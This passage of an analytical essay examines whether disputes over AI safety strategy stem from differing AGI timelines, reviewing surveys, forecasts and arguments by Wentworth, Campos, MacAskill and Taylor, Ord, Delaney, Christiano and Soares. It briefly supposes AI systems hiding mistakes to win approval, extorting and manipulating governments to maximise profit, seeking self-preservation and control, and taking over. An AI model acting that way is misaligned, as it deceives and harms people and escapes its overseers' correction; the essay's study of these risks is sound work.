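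The sceptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long wait. AI that can do 95% of cognitive tasks might still need people for the rest, as self-driving cars have. It might lack the robots needed to gain power over physical resources, or useful training data might run out. People might adopt it slowly or decide not to use it. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without wide deployment, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

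The question about displacement is hard to interpret. A reader of the institute's summary asked whether displacement would include humans who defer to AI advisers that faithfully represent them, or humans who gradually turn into AIs. Two people could agree about how powerful AI will be in 2100 and still answer differently because they disagree about who would count as in charge.

Whether this is a disagreement about timelines depends on which event is being timed, as it did for the people Cotra describes. Most of it would remain if people agreed on when powerful AI will arrive, but much of it might disappear if they agreed on when AI will displace humans. Another part of the survey also suggests this. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause at least one of several severe harms over the next thousand years: human extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average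 wellbeing to below 4 out of 10.

| When the harm happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(These are medians, so the columns don't add up exactly.) Over the whole period the groups nearly agree, differing mainly in when they expect the harm. One sceptic, alias James, said his view of the risk would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. This is the strongest evidence in the project that dates matter.

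It applies less well to extinction. The concerned group's estimate for the whole set of harms before 2100 was about five times the sceptics'. For AI deliberately causing human extinction by then, the medians were 12% and 0.02%, a 600-fold difference. Rosenberg and colleagues name four main sources of the disagreement: how long it will take for AI to far exceed humans in every relevant domain, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be even for advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. They also found a difference in outlook that went beyond AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument, while the concerned group thought of the many species that died out after humans arrived.

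### What do people disagree about when they argue in public?

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied ordinary conversation, using nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews that often deal with AI. People may argue differently in public than volunteers do when they spend eight weeks answering forecasting questions. The researchers first posted the paper in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026.

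Koçak and colleagues used language models to extract each guest's conclusions about AI risk and the premises that supported them, including unstated ones. Two models did each task independently, and a third compared their work and made the final decision. The models then sorted the premises into five types and compared optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones, looking for pairs of premises that couldn't both be true. The researchers call each such conflict a divergence. A "root" divergence doesn't depend on any other, while a "derivative" divergence would disappear if the two speakers settled its root.

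For existential risk, the models found 7,526 pairs of arguments with incompatible conclusions. The table gives the average share of each type of premise in their root divergences. The last column gives the share we would expect if people disagreed about each type in proportion to how often they used it.

| Type of premise | What it states | Share of root divergences | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
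| Causal | One thing leads to another | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | Something will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | Something is or was the case | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative | Something is good or bad | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definitional | What a term means | about 4% | about 5.5% |

The 25.7% isn't limited to disagreement about timelines, because a forecast here is any claim about the future. For example, Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, made a forecast with no timeline when he predicted on the podcast that an AI trying to manipulate someone will have to get past that person's own AI assistant.

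Koçak and colleagues compare LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. One source of the two men's disagreement is a forecast about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, which concerns takeoff speed rather than dates. Another is the causal question of whether a large number of well-behaved AIs could make a catastrophic failure recoverable.

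Still, some disagreement about dates may be counted in the other rows. When the models grouped the optimists' causal arguments, they identified ten speakers who relied on there being no credible near-term path to superintelligence, which is partly a claim about timing. The true share for timelines could be well below a quarter, but these figures can't rule out that it is higher.

The percentages also measure something different from the Shapley shares for Cara and Dan, which divided up the gap between their estimates. Koçak and colleagues count conflicts between premises, and they give a conflict that hardly affects the conclusion the same weight as one that decides it. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, which suggests the extraction was reliable but doesn't test whether the models compared the arguments correctly. The guests on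 one podcast are also not a representative sample of people who argue about AI.

Forecasts matter much more in the podcast's other big argument, about jobs, where they make up 47.8% of root divergences. Optimists expect new jobs to replace the old ones, as they have before, while pessimists expect that this won't happen with AI. On existential risk, the guests more often disagree about how AI would behave and whether people could control it.

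### Does an estimate of the risk settle the strategy?

Koçak and colleagues point out that the adversarial collaboration also traced disagreement to forecasts and causal models rather than moral conflict. It did, but its main question, how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, could hardly have produced any other result. Someone's answer depends on what they think will happen, not on how much they care about it (in the terms of the agreement test, on P and Q but not U). The same people might disagree about values if asked what to give up to reduce the risk.

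The two groups might also agree on policy despite their different risk estimates. One sceptic in the collaboration thought there should be "no difference in the policy response" to a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying, since both are far too high. The groups' median estimates for AI killing that many people were 1% and 32%. If the sceptic is right, much of the disagreement about risk makes no difference to policy. Other sceptics also described their own estimates as worryingly high.

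How much risk is needed to justify action depends on the policy, though. A 1% risk of losing most of humanity could justify a lot of safety research and perhaps a costly slowdown, but a much larger risk would justify more drastic measures. In the threshold model, someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 25% could both support funding research, but only the second might support a pause, because a pause has a higher threshold.

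The project does include one forecast that seems to bear directly on strategy. Participants considered an enforced international agreement, reached by 2030, to halt AI capabilities research for at least six months. If that happened, the concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe would fall from 25% to 9%, and the sceptics' from 0.10% to 0.09%. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants treated the forecast events as signs of what else must have happened. A world whose governments had agreed to stop AI research would probably be more cautious in other ways too, so the fall from 25% to 9% doesn't measure how much danger the pause itself would remove.

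Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closer to asking about strategy. He surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience, most of them academics, and asked when we should build AGI, with options ranging from never to as fast as possible. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Field calls the answers "timelines", but they are preferences rather than predictions.

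Respondents also rated nine statements about AI from "strongly disagree" (1) to "strongly agree" (5), and their answers tended to fall into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool. They thought future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off an AI that behaved badly, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Others saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

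The clusters matched people's preferences about when to build AGI. Those who wanted it soon rated the statement that we can always just turn off our AIs 3.4 on average, while those who wanted it never to be built rated it 1.8. In this sample, views about strategy were associated with views about controllability. This is consistent with Rosenberg and colleagues' findings on AI's goals and Koçak and colleagues' findings on causal premises.

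Another statement was that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", and 42% of respondents agreed. The average rating was 3.18 among academics and 1.86 among safety researchers, and Field reports that ratings correlated strongly with other beliefs. But the statement combines a forecast with a judgement about priorities, so someone might reject it and still expect AGI to take fifty years. Agreeing with it also didn't always mean indifference to risk. Since 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

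Field's survey can't show how much people's predicted dates contributed to their preferences, because his questions didn't separate those dates from their other beliefs. The sample is also small and probably unrepresentative. Only about 10% of the people he emailed replied, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Safety researchers made up 9% of respondents, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme.

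### Did the disputes narrow as forecasts shortened?

The change in AI forecasts since 2020 allows a rough test of whether disagreements about strategy come from expecting AI late. If they do, the disagreements should have shrunk when almost everyone started to expect AI sooner. Over five years, the average AGI forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, fell from about 50 years away to about 5, according to figures Ord cites in his essay for Forethought.

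Even people known for long timelines have shortened them. As Ord relates, Toner observed that before ChatGPT's release in 2022, a "short" timeline meant AGI in about 10 to 20 years, while a "long" one meant there was no sign of it arriving in the next 30 years, if it came this century at all. By 2025, when she wrote, many people on the long side expected human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, a range that had earlier counted as short.

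At least one strategic dispute seems to have narrowed, and it appears to have been about timelines. People who expected advanced AI to be far off used to argue that any work on controlling it was premature. That is harder to argue for someone who now expects human-level AI within 20 years, because other people once gave a 20-year timeline as the reason to start immediately. The dispute hasn't vanished, as the 42% in Field's survey show, but the argument for waiting has lost ground among people who follow the subject closely.

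All four main disputes about strategy continue in late 2026, even though most of the people involved expect powerful AI much sooner than they did in 2020. So the disputes can't have lasted only because people thought powerful AI was far off.

Timelines may still contribute to disagreements about alignment strategy, because forecasts have become shorter but still differ. A gap between 15 and 40 years has become something more like a gap between 3 and 15. The new gap is smaller, but it may matter more for choosing a plan. A research programme that needs ten years would have time to finish under either of the old forecasts, but only under the longer of the new ones.

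Shorter timelines can create a disagreement even between people whose forecasts match. Cara and Dan agree if both put the chance of early arrival at 20%, but would disagree if both raised it to 70%.

The evidence that shortened people's timelines also changed their other beliefs. A theorist who began working on language models after ChatGPT might have done so because powerful AI seemed closer, or because it was clearer what kind of system to prepare for. One of the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration, under the alias Riley, made a similar point about the possibility of METR finding dangerous abilities in AI by 2030. That finding would mean shorter timelines but also a better chance of an adequate policy response, and Riley didn't know which effect would be larger.

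## When does a different date change the best plan?

Timelines can only cause a dispute about strategy if the best plan depends on the date. Some people who take AI risk seriously think it rarely does.

### The case that dates rarely matter

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (2022) that someone choosing what to research only needs to know whether AI will take off within about 18 months. He suspected that six months would be enough to implement, test and deploy the best alignment idea available at any given time, but he allowed 18 because people underestimate how long projects take. If a competent team needs longer, he said, it has usually run into an unsolved research problem. He concluded that until 18 months before takeoff, researchers should be improving their understanding and looking for better ideas,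 whether AI is 10 years away or 100.

His threshold for training people is about five years. A mentor might have to choose between a brilliant student who needs three to five years of study and an experienced researcher who can contribute now but won't improve much. If AI is more than about five years away, the student has time to become useful, and how much further away it is hardly affects the choice.

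Both thresholds are lead times, the delay between starting something and benefiting from it, so a longer delay would raise them. When a commenter asked Wentworth what he would think if deploying an alignment idea took five years, he replied that he would then care a little about the difference between 10 years and 100, but still not much about the difference between 30 and 100. The same commenter objected that some research becomes useful only after a long period of work. Wentworth disagreed, because he thinks the foundational work that matters solves problems blocking many approaches at once, so each solution is useful immediately. If he is wrong, the threshold for such research is the length of the research programme. He agreed with other critics that it matters which architecture produces the first dangerous AI, but he considers that a separate question from the date.

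Miles Brundage, who worked on AI policy at OpenAI, also argued in 2022 that most useful policy actions are the same across the plausible range of timelines, though he accepted that someone expecting AI in one year should act differently from someone expecting it in 100. In his view, companies need to assess risks more rigorously and coordinate with each other, governments need to start regulating, and both need competent, well-intentioned staff. Between 2020 and 2022 he and his colleagues correctly expected AI to get much better at generating text and images, but he said this didn't help them prepare very much because people still had to examine each system once it existed. Holly Elmore, in *Enough about AI timelines* (2025), likewise urges people to pick interventions that work on any timeline, which in her case means campaigning for a pause.

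The researcher Carl Shulman replied to Brundage that some interventions cost so much that whether they are worth funding depends on the probability of early AI. His examples included funding a preferred AI company at the frontier and spending on AI chip production or American politics, which could absorb billions of dollars a year. Suppose a programme would do $20 billion worth of good if AI arrived within ten years, and none otherwise. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of AI arriving by then should pay up to $2 billion for the programme, and someone who thinks the chance is 40% should pay up to $8 billion. If the programme costs $5 billion, they disagree about whether to fund it only because their timelines differ.

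Brundage agreed that funding a company could be more sensitive to timelines than his own examples. But he thought it was less sensitive than it first appears, since a well-funded company might also improve norms and public attitudes over a longer period. Wentworth considered the idea of buying up the world's AI chips. Chip companies would raise prices within months and increase production within about two years, and new companies would enter the market within about five. So he thought nobody would seriously consider the purchase unless AI was around five years away. His reasoning seems right about chips, but Shulman's point is more general. A person with a median of 10 years and a person with a median of 30 will usually give very different probabilities of AI arriving in the next ten years, even if both medians are beyond Wentworth's thresholds.

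### Forecasts have reached the thresholds

When Wentworth wrote, most forecasters were very confident that AI wouldn't take off within 18 months. Even then, *Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research (timelines 2 of ?)*, a reply to him, accepted his thresholds but rejected his conclusion. It put the chance of a sudden, explosive takeoff within five years at about 5%, and concluded that this made mentorship and slow research programmes somewhat less valuable.

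Many people now give much higher probabilities. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) roughly doubled its author's estimate of the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, from around 15% to a bit below 30%. Lifland and colleagues put the chance of AI as good as top experts before 2028 at 35–65%, when 2028 was less than 14 months away. By Wentworth's own reasoning, someone who believes that forecast should already be thinking about which existing alignment ideas to deploy, while someone who puts the chance at 2% should carry on with long-term research.

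In *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress* (2025), Mowshowitz quotes Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, as saying that a median of 15 years rather than 6 makes little difference to what people should do. But he thinks that going from a 20% to a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated within three years should potentially make a substantial difference. So whether the median is 2040 or 2050 may matter little in practice, while two people who agree on the median could still disagree about the next two years and need different plans.

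### What would people do differently before and after 2030?

Siméon Campos thought that even a few years' difference in when AGI arrives should change how people approach AI governance. His *AGI Timelines in Governance* (2022) compares a world in which AGI arrives before 2030 with one in which it arrives later. Each percentage below is his probability that a piece of advice applies more strongly in the world it is given for than in the other.

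| If AGI arrives before 2030 | If AGI arrives after 2030 |
|---|---|
| Encourage a security mindset in the companies already building AI (85%) | Build the wider community of people who care about the problem (90%) |
| Recruit senior researchers and highly motivated young people (80%) | Build an AI safety community in China (80%) |
| Beware of large-scale coordination efforts, which are slow (80%) | Work with national governments (65%) |
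| Focus on how companies govern themselves (75%) | |
| Avoid publicising AGI risk to the general public (60%) | |

Most of these changes follow from how long some work takes to have an effect. An undergraduate who becomes interested in AI safety may take many years to make their greatest contribution, and advocates may take years to change public opinion enough for politicians to act. The rest follow from who is likely to control AGI development. Campos gave an 85% chance that, if AGI came before 2030, an organisation already trying to build it in 2022 would be the one to succeed. If it came later, he expected governments and many more companies to be competing, with China more likely to lead.

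Misha Yagudin pointed out in a comment that the percentages don't show how much the date matters. If there is a 90% chance that community building is more valuable on later timelines, it could be twice as valuable or 2% more valuable, and only the larger difference would be likely to change anyone's plan.

Four years later, Campos's expectations about the period before 2030 look mostly right. The leading AI companies all existed in 2022, although Campos ranked OpenAI and DeepMind as the most likely winners and didn't name Anthropic, whose revenue in May was equivalent to $47 billion a year (Wiblin, 2026, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*). Campos also gave a 60% chance that the supply of computing power would still be concentrated in a few companies if AGI came early. According to Wiblin, the number of machines that print AI chips is growing by only about 20% a year, and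 in January Forethought still described the United States as controlling the hardware supply chain.

Campos gave a 70% chance that national policy wouldn't have strong positive effects before an early AGI. By "strong" he meant something like forcing companies to keep their most advanced models cut off from outside networks during training. Haydn Belfield, who worked on AI policy, replied that governments were bound to play a central part and that the European Union was already drafting rules for general-purpose AI. Belfield was right that governments would act, since the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, but the Act's requirements for documentation and risk management fall well short of what Campos had in mind.

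Campos's advice not to publicise AGI risk is the part of his advice that applies least today. He worried that publicity would tempt governments to join the race, and said the advice held only while they knew little about AGI, which is no longer the case. Mowshowitz relates that by September 2025 a senior White House official was publicly arguing that the idea of imminent AGI had been proven wrong. So people who disagree about publicity today can't be disagreeing for Campos's original reason.

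### How much good could someone do on each timeline?

A plan that suits an early date still isn't worth following if it would achieve very little. In Forethought's note on leverage, Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor tried to estimate how much good a person could do in each of their three scenarios, in which AI research is automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045.

They divided the good into two kinds:

- takeover impact = reduction in the chance of AI takeover × value of the future without a takeover
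- trajectory impact = increase in the value of the future without a takeover × chance of avoiding a takeover

Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future without one would be good. Work to improve that future, such as making a human coup less likely, helps only if AI doesn't take over.

Their figures for the value of the future without a takeover each come from multiplying four probabilities: that a tiny group doesn't seize nearly all power, that no other catastrophe ruins things, that enough people in power have good values, and that they then think and cooperate well enough to act on those values. Taylor's 0.21 for 2027 is 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50, and her 0.27 for 2035 is 0.80 × 0.96 × 0.65 × 0.55. (Her four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16 rather than the 0.14 she reports, but 2035 still comes out highest.)

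The middle date does best because the main dangers move in opposite directions as the date gets later. Taylor thinks that if the United States gained a decisive lead, the risk of a coup there would be about 22% in the 2027 scenario, when everything happens suddenly, but only 7% in the 2045 one. The chance that China gains such a lead rises from 10% to 50%, and she puts the risk of extreme concentration of power if that happens at around 50%.

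MacAskill and Taylor value the future roughly 30–50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. By that estimate, cutting the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario does as much good as cutting it by up to about 1.5 points in the 2027 one. If someone also thinks the 2035 scenario is twice as likely, the cut in the 2027 scenario would have to be up to about 3 points.

Whether someone passes the 1.5-point test depends on what they can contribute. MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably pass. If AI comes soon, few people will be working on the problem and nobody will have time to train more, so those already able to help are especially valuable.

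Money is different because it takes time to spend well. A funder who wanted to spend tens of billions of dollars before the end of 2027 would struggle to find enough good projects, since organisations first have to hire and train people. With more time, funders can expand projects gradually. They may also be able to pay for AI workers, which could be copied instead of recruited. Their investments can also grow. The effective altruism community, which provides much of the money for this work, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, its resources would multiply by 2 to 6 between 2027 and 2035. Other people's resources would grow as well, so the extra money wouldn't do 2 to 6 times as much good. Still, MacAskill and Taylor think funders should probably plan for dates nearer 2035.

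For trajectory impact, they tentatively favour dates around 2045. They expect a lower risk of takeover on longer timelines, because people will have had longer to prepare and progress after automation will probably be slower. If, hypothetically, the chance of avoiding takeover were 70% in 2027 and 90% in 2045, the same improvement to the future would be worth about 29% more in the 2045 scenario. They don't know whether improvements would be easier or harder to make by then, because people would understand the problem better but the AI safety community would probably have less influence over AI developers.

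These estimates are rough, and several of the probabilities are guesses. But even if the true ratio were 1.2 or 2 instead of 1.5, differences between people would often matter more. For example, a student who won't finish training until 2030 can do almost nothing about a takeover in 2028, however valuable the future at stake.

### Should you get a master's degree?

In *Timelines to what?* (2026), Trevor Levin gives an example in which one person's best choice changes twice while their forecast stays the same. The person is deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. They would do no useful work while studying, but the degree would make them 40% more effective each year from 2029 to 2036.

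If they treat a median date of the end of 2033 as a deadline, the options tie, because seven years of ordinary work is worth as much as five years at 1.4 times the effectiveness. Levin says that using a whole distribution instead of a median slightly favors the degree.

He then replaces the arrival date with the dates when people will make the most important decisions about AI, since some of those decisions will come after the technology arrives. Using estimates from Greenblatt, he places 15% of the importance before 2029, 45% between 2029 and 2036, and 40% later. The student would miss the first 15% but gain 40% of the next 45%, which is 18%, so getting the degree is the better plan.

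Finally, Levin adjusts for leverage by counting work before 2029 three times as heavily as work from 2029 to 2036, and work after 2036 a third as heavily. He does this because fewer people are working on the problem now and it is easier to see which companies and politicians matter. After he rescales the figures to add up to 100%, the period before 2029 has 44% of the total and the period from 2029 to 2036 has 43%.

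| What the calculation uses | Lost by studying | Gained from the degree |
|---|---|---|
| Median date as a deadline | 2 years' work | 2 years' work |
| Importance of decisions | 15% | 18% |
| Importance, adjusted for leverage | 44% | 17% |

Levin says his multipliers may be totally wrong, because he adapted them from a survey that asked a slightly different question. But his result doesn't depend on their accuracy. With his other figures, the degree is the worse choice if work before 2029 counts for more than 1.2 times as much as work in the next eight years. Two people with identical forecasts could therefore disagree about the degree because one thinks early work counts 10% more and the other thinks 30% more.

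### Planning for the whole distribution

Ord wants people to plan for every date they consider credible. In his essay for Forethought, he recommends hedging against early AI by putting more effort into short timelines than their probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for AI that arrives early. He thinks governments, universities and civil society should do much more of this hedging. People who already work on AI risk may be doing enough, or even too much, in which case they are betting on early AI rather than insuring against it.

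His other advice is for people preparing for AI to come late. By 2035, the US will be in the presidential term after next, a crash might have ruined today's leading AI companies, and China might have its own advanced chip industry. He says they should be more open to ideas that wouldn't work now and less willing to compromise their values to please the people currently in power. They should also avoid making claims that would discredit them if nothing dramatic has happened by 2035.

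Ord also defends work that takes years to produce results, such as founding a research field, completing a PhD or writing a book. He used to think it was too late to write another book, since a book needs about five years to have much effect. But he gives only a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value.

Whether that is enough depends on the alternative. Suppose the book would do three times as much good as the best quick project if it came out in time, and none otherwise. It is then worth 2.4 times as much as the quick project at a 20% chance of being too late, and 1.2 times as much at 60%. By the formula used for Cara and Dan's grants, 1 − p/f, the author should switch only if the chance of being too late exceeds two-thirds. Two people who put that chance at 20% and 60% would therefore agree that the book was worth writing.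 If the book were only 1.5 times as good as the quick project, the threshold would fall to one-third and they would disagree about whether to write it.

Ord notes that direct work on AI safety currently has an extra advantage because few people do it, and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. Overall, he guesses that someone whose best option takes 5 to 10 years to produce results should stick with it about half the time. His estimate suggests that timelines matter a good deal for individual careers, and that many people who abandon slow projects when forecasts shorten are making a mistake.

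### Can long-timeline work wait?

People often argue that short-timeline work should come first because it can't wait. If AI arrives in two years, anything planned for year three is useless, but if it arrives in twenty, researchers can switch to slower projects once that becomes clear. On this view, even someone who thinks early arrival is unlikely should start with the urgent work.

Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, counts this flexibility as a reason to focus on shorter timelines, but notes that some long-timeline work can't wait either. It needs serial time, meaning calendar time for steps that must happen in order, so adding people or money later doesn't make up for a late start. Negotiators may need to agree on small measures before a larger treaty is possible. A movement that doubles in size every four years would quadruple in the eight years its founders might otherwise spend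 waiting to see whether AI comes early. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill started Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and it took 17 years to pass 10,000 members.

Work planned for short timelines can still be useful if AI comes late, since it can build up a research community that moves on to other problems. Long-term research may also be useful if AI comes early. Vladimir Nesov argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) that people can hand their unfinished work to AI systems that can do research. The case for starting slow work early is strongest when its progress compounds. If a slow project would lose little by starting later, there is more reason to do urgent work first.

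Delaney thinks the arguments for short timelines are slightly stronger overall and suggests focusing on about the 30th percentile, the date by which a person thinks AI is 30% likely to have arrived. He also argues that the best focus can depend on how dangerous someone thinks AI is. An optimist who thinks AI is dangerous mainly if it comes unusually soon should concentrate on early dates. A pessimist who thinks early AI would almost certainly be fatal should concentrate on later dates, when success is more likely.

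In a made-up example, two people each give AI a 20% chance of arriving early and an 80% chance of arriving late. Each can halve the odds of catastrophe in the case they prepare for. Halving the odds reduces the risk most when the outcome is uncertain. It lowers a 60% risk to 43%, but a 95% risk only to 90.5%.

| | Risk if AI is early | Risk if AI is late | Expected benefit of preparing for early AI | Expected benefit of preparing for late AI |
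|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 20% | 5% | 1.8 points | 1.9 points |
| Pessimist | 95% | 60% | 0.9 points | 13.7 points |

The optimist finds preparing for early AI and preparing for late AI almost equally worthwhile, even though early arrival is only a quarter as likely. The pessimist should prepare almost entirely for late AI. Their timelines are identical, but an onlooker who saw the optimist rushing to finish something by 2028 and the pessimist starting a ten-year project would probably guess that the optimist's were shorter.

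### The same timeline, different plans

People who agree about both the risk and the date may still be right to do different things. Delaney thinks people in key government roles or at frontier AI companies should focus on very short timelines, and school pupils on longer ones, even if they all have the same forecast. Someone inside a company may be able to change how it tests a model next month. A sixteen-year-old can't, but could be running a research group in 2042. A politician starting out in state government is most useful if AI comes late enough for them to reach national office.

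Campos applies the same reasoning to funders and individuals. When a critic objected to planning around a single date, he agreed that large funders should spread their money across the distribution of possible dates. He said he would like them to fund AI safety work in China, even though his own timelines were fairly short. But he thought most individuals and small organisations would lose too much by spreading their efforts this way, and should aim to solve their part of the problem by a particular year. A funder might therefore support one researcher working towards 2028 and another working towards 2040, without either researcher being wrong about when AI will arrive.

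If two people in the agreement test still choose different projects after adopting the same timeline, they may disagree about what works or what matters, or they may not disagree at all. To find out, we can ask each of them what the other should do. The company researcher and the sixteen-year-old could each endorse the other's plan, whereas Cara thinks Dan is funding the wrong programme.

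## Does the choice between prosaic and foundational research depend on timelines?

Cara and Dan's disagreement simplifies a real one. Alignment researchers have argued for years about whether to study the kind of AI that companies already know how to build, or to look first for a theory of intelligence that would apply to any AI. Timelines seem bound to matter to this choice, because developing such a theory would take a long time.

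### The case for prosaic research

Paul Christiano argued for prosaic research in a November 2016 essay. He thought there was more than a 10% chance that people would build AGI without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. They would probably train it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. In his example, an AI-run company that learns to maximise its profit might sell cheaper goods, but it might also extort people and manipulate governments. Nobody knew how to write a score for what people really want.

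Nobody in 2016 knew what the eventual system would look like, which was an obvious objection, but Christiano replied that this ignorance can reduce researchers' productivity only so much. Suppose the most likely design has a 25% chance of being the right one. Researchers who prepare for it will be right a quarter of the time, so knowing the right design in advance would make them at most four times as productive.

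His argument depended partly on timelines. He thought AGI was more likely to be prosaic if it came soon. He also guessed that an hour of alignment work would matter about ten times as much if AI came within 15 years, because each extra hour achieves less as more people join the field. On that guess, someone who put the chance of AI within 15 years at only 20% should still have given that case about 70% of the weight in their plans. So the essay gave people with long timelines a reason to do prosaic work too.

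Some MIRI researchers believed that aligning prosaic AGI was infeasible. Christiano thought the evidence for this was weak and that it was worth trying to find out whether they were right. If they were, he wrote, people couldn't expect to catch up on alignment after building AGI, and would have to rely on coordination to prevent a catastrophe.

Prosaic research can be theoretical, and foundational research can include experiments. Christiano's own work later became so mathematical that the essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* doubted it would help, because nearly all progress in deep learning (the training of large neural networks) has come from trial and error. Wentworth, meanwhile, accepts that experiments may be the best way to improve the foundations.

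### The case for foundational research

Researchers at MIRI wanted solutions that would still work after a large increase in the AI's abilities. Taylor et al. (2016) considered a method unsatisfactory in the long term if it worked only because the AI hadn't discovered some fact or thought of some strategy.

In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth (2023) argues that this requires theory. If engineers in 1600 had wanted to build a mile-high tower as soon as possible, he says, they should have started by testing materials and working out the mathematics of structures, rather than by building slightly taller and taller towers, and put it all together only near the end. Modern engineers can often build a new kind of bridge correctly on the first try because they have that mathematics, but nobody has an equivalent for minds.

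Without it, he argues, people can easily measure the wrong thing. Suppose engineers want to stop a device from leaking secrets by radio, so they make sure the signal is uncorrelated with the secrets. A spy can still recover the secrets from subtler statistical patterns. If the engineers instead make sure that the signal and the secrets have no mutual information, a quantity from information theory, no spy can learn anything about the secrets from the signal. Wentworth wants equally robust definitions of ideas such as "agent" and "goal".

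Wentworth also thinks trial and error fails when people don't notice the problem. Companies train AI partly on human approval, which rewards it for hiding mistakes as well as avoiding them. He gives roughly a 10% chance that people can align AI simply by rewarding good behaviour and fixing problems as they appear.

Wentworth's own research is on natural abstraction, the idea that very different minds will arrive at the same concepts because of how the world works. For example, the molecules of a gas collide so chaotically that nobody can predict their individual paths for long. Any mind, human or artificial, that wants to predict the gas has to use a few summary quantities, such as its total energy and volume. Wentworth hopes that a general theory of natural abstraction would let people reliably locate concepts inside an AI, choose a good goal among them, and direct the AI towards it.

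### The two programmes today

Few people work on Wentworth's problem. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, part of a survey of the field, estimates that the equivalent of 1 to 10 full-time researchers do. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth says that he and his colleague David Lorell spent 2023 and 2024 mainly on one mathematical tool and are now looking for the next step. One reader replied that they were making little progress given how close they had said they were, and that they were trying to build a general theory from too few examples.

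Other people are starting foundational work despite short timelines. *Research Agenda*, a plan for building an AI's model of the world separately from the rest of the AI, has a self-imposed deadline of 2030. In June 2026, alignment researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute joined Timaeus, an alignment theory group, to form a non-profit called Sequent. According to *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026), they think alignment "is not on track" and want techniques that give people more confidence in the safety of superintelligence.

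Prosaic research is much larger than foundational research, and AI companies do some of it themselves, although Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) puts safety staff at less than 5% of the workforce at each of five large companies.

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), Wentworth attributes the dominance of prosaic work to career incentives, not to people expecting AI soon. He argues that newcomers who pick hard problems get nowhere and leave, while those who pick easy ones get results and more funding. He compares the field to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. A reviewer replied that much of this is sensible prioritisation, since people should work where they can make progress. They could disagree about this whether AI was five or fifty years away.

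### Some research can't be hurried

The clearest reason timelines could matter is that some research has to be done in sequence. Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, illustrated this with a toy model in which aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of those, 900 can be done in parallel in five-year chunks, so 180 researchers could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four chunks that take 25 years each, no matter how many people are hired.

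If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time, so anything that brings AGI two years closer is fatal, even if it also completes all 900 years of parallel work. Soares was replying to AI researchers who say their work speeds up alignment more than it speeds up AI.

Soares thinks observing how current systems behave is fairly easy to divide among many people, while developing new concepts isn't. A field may have to train a generation of researchers in a half-right framework before some of them can replace it. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years won't be enough, however many people join, and Soares considers even 25 years optimistic.

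A commenter on MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* thought a breakthrough could come much sooner. People might solve alignment within ten years, the commenter argued, because perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach. The commenter cited Newton, Einstein and Darwin as examples of sudden advances, though Darwin had worked on his theory for about twenty years before publishing it, so a breakthrough can take longer than it appears to from outside.

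Taken literally, Soares's model makes the date of AGI very important. Twenty-five years of work starting now would end in late 2051. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts implied only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the work would probably finish in time on their forecast, but very probably not on Kokotajlo's.

Even so, someone who believes the model has no reason to switch to prosaic research when their timeline shortens. Cara and Dan were choosing between two programmes that could each succeed alone, but in Soares's model people need to finish both kinds of work. If AGI is ten years away, finishing only the parallel part won't save anyone, so the only thing that helps is delaying AGI.

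### Does an early date tell us what kind of AI to expect?

Timelines might also matter because they are evidence about which methods will produce the first dangerous AI. If it arrives within ten years, it will probably resemble today's models, so studying them is useful. If it takes thirty, it may have a different basic design, and much of what researchers learned from current models might not apply. A commenter made this argument in reply to Wentworth's 2022 post on timelines.

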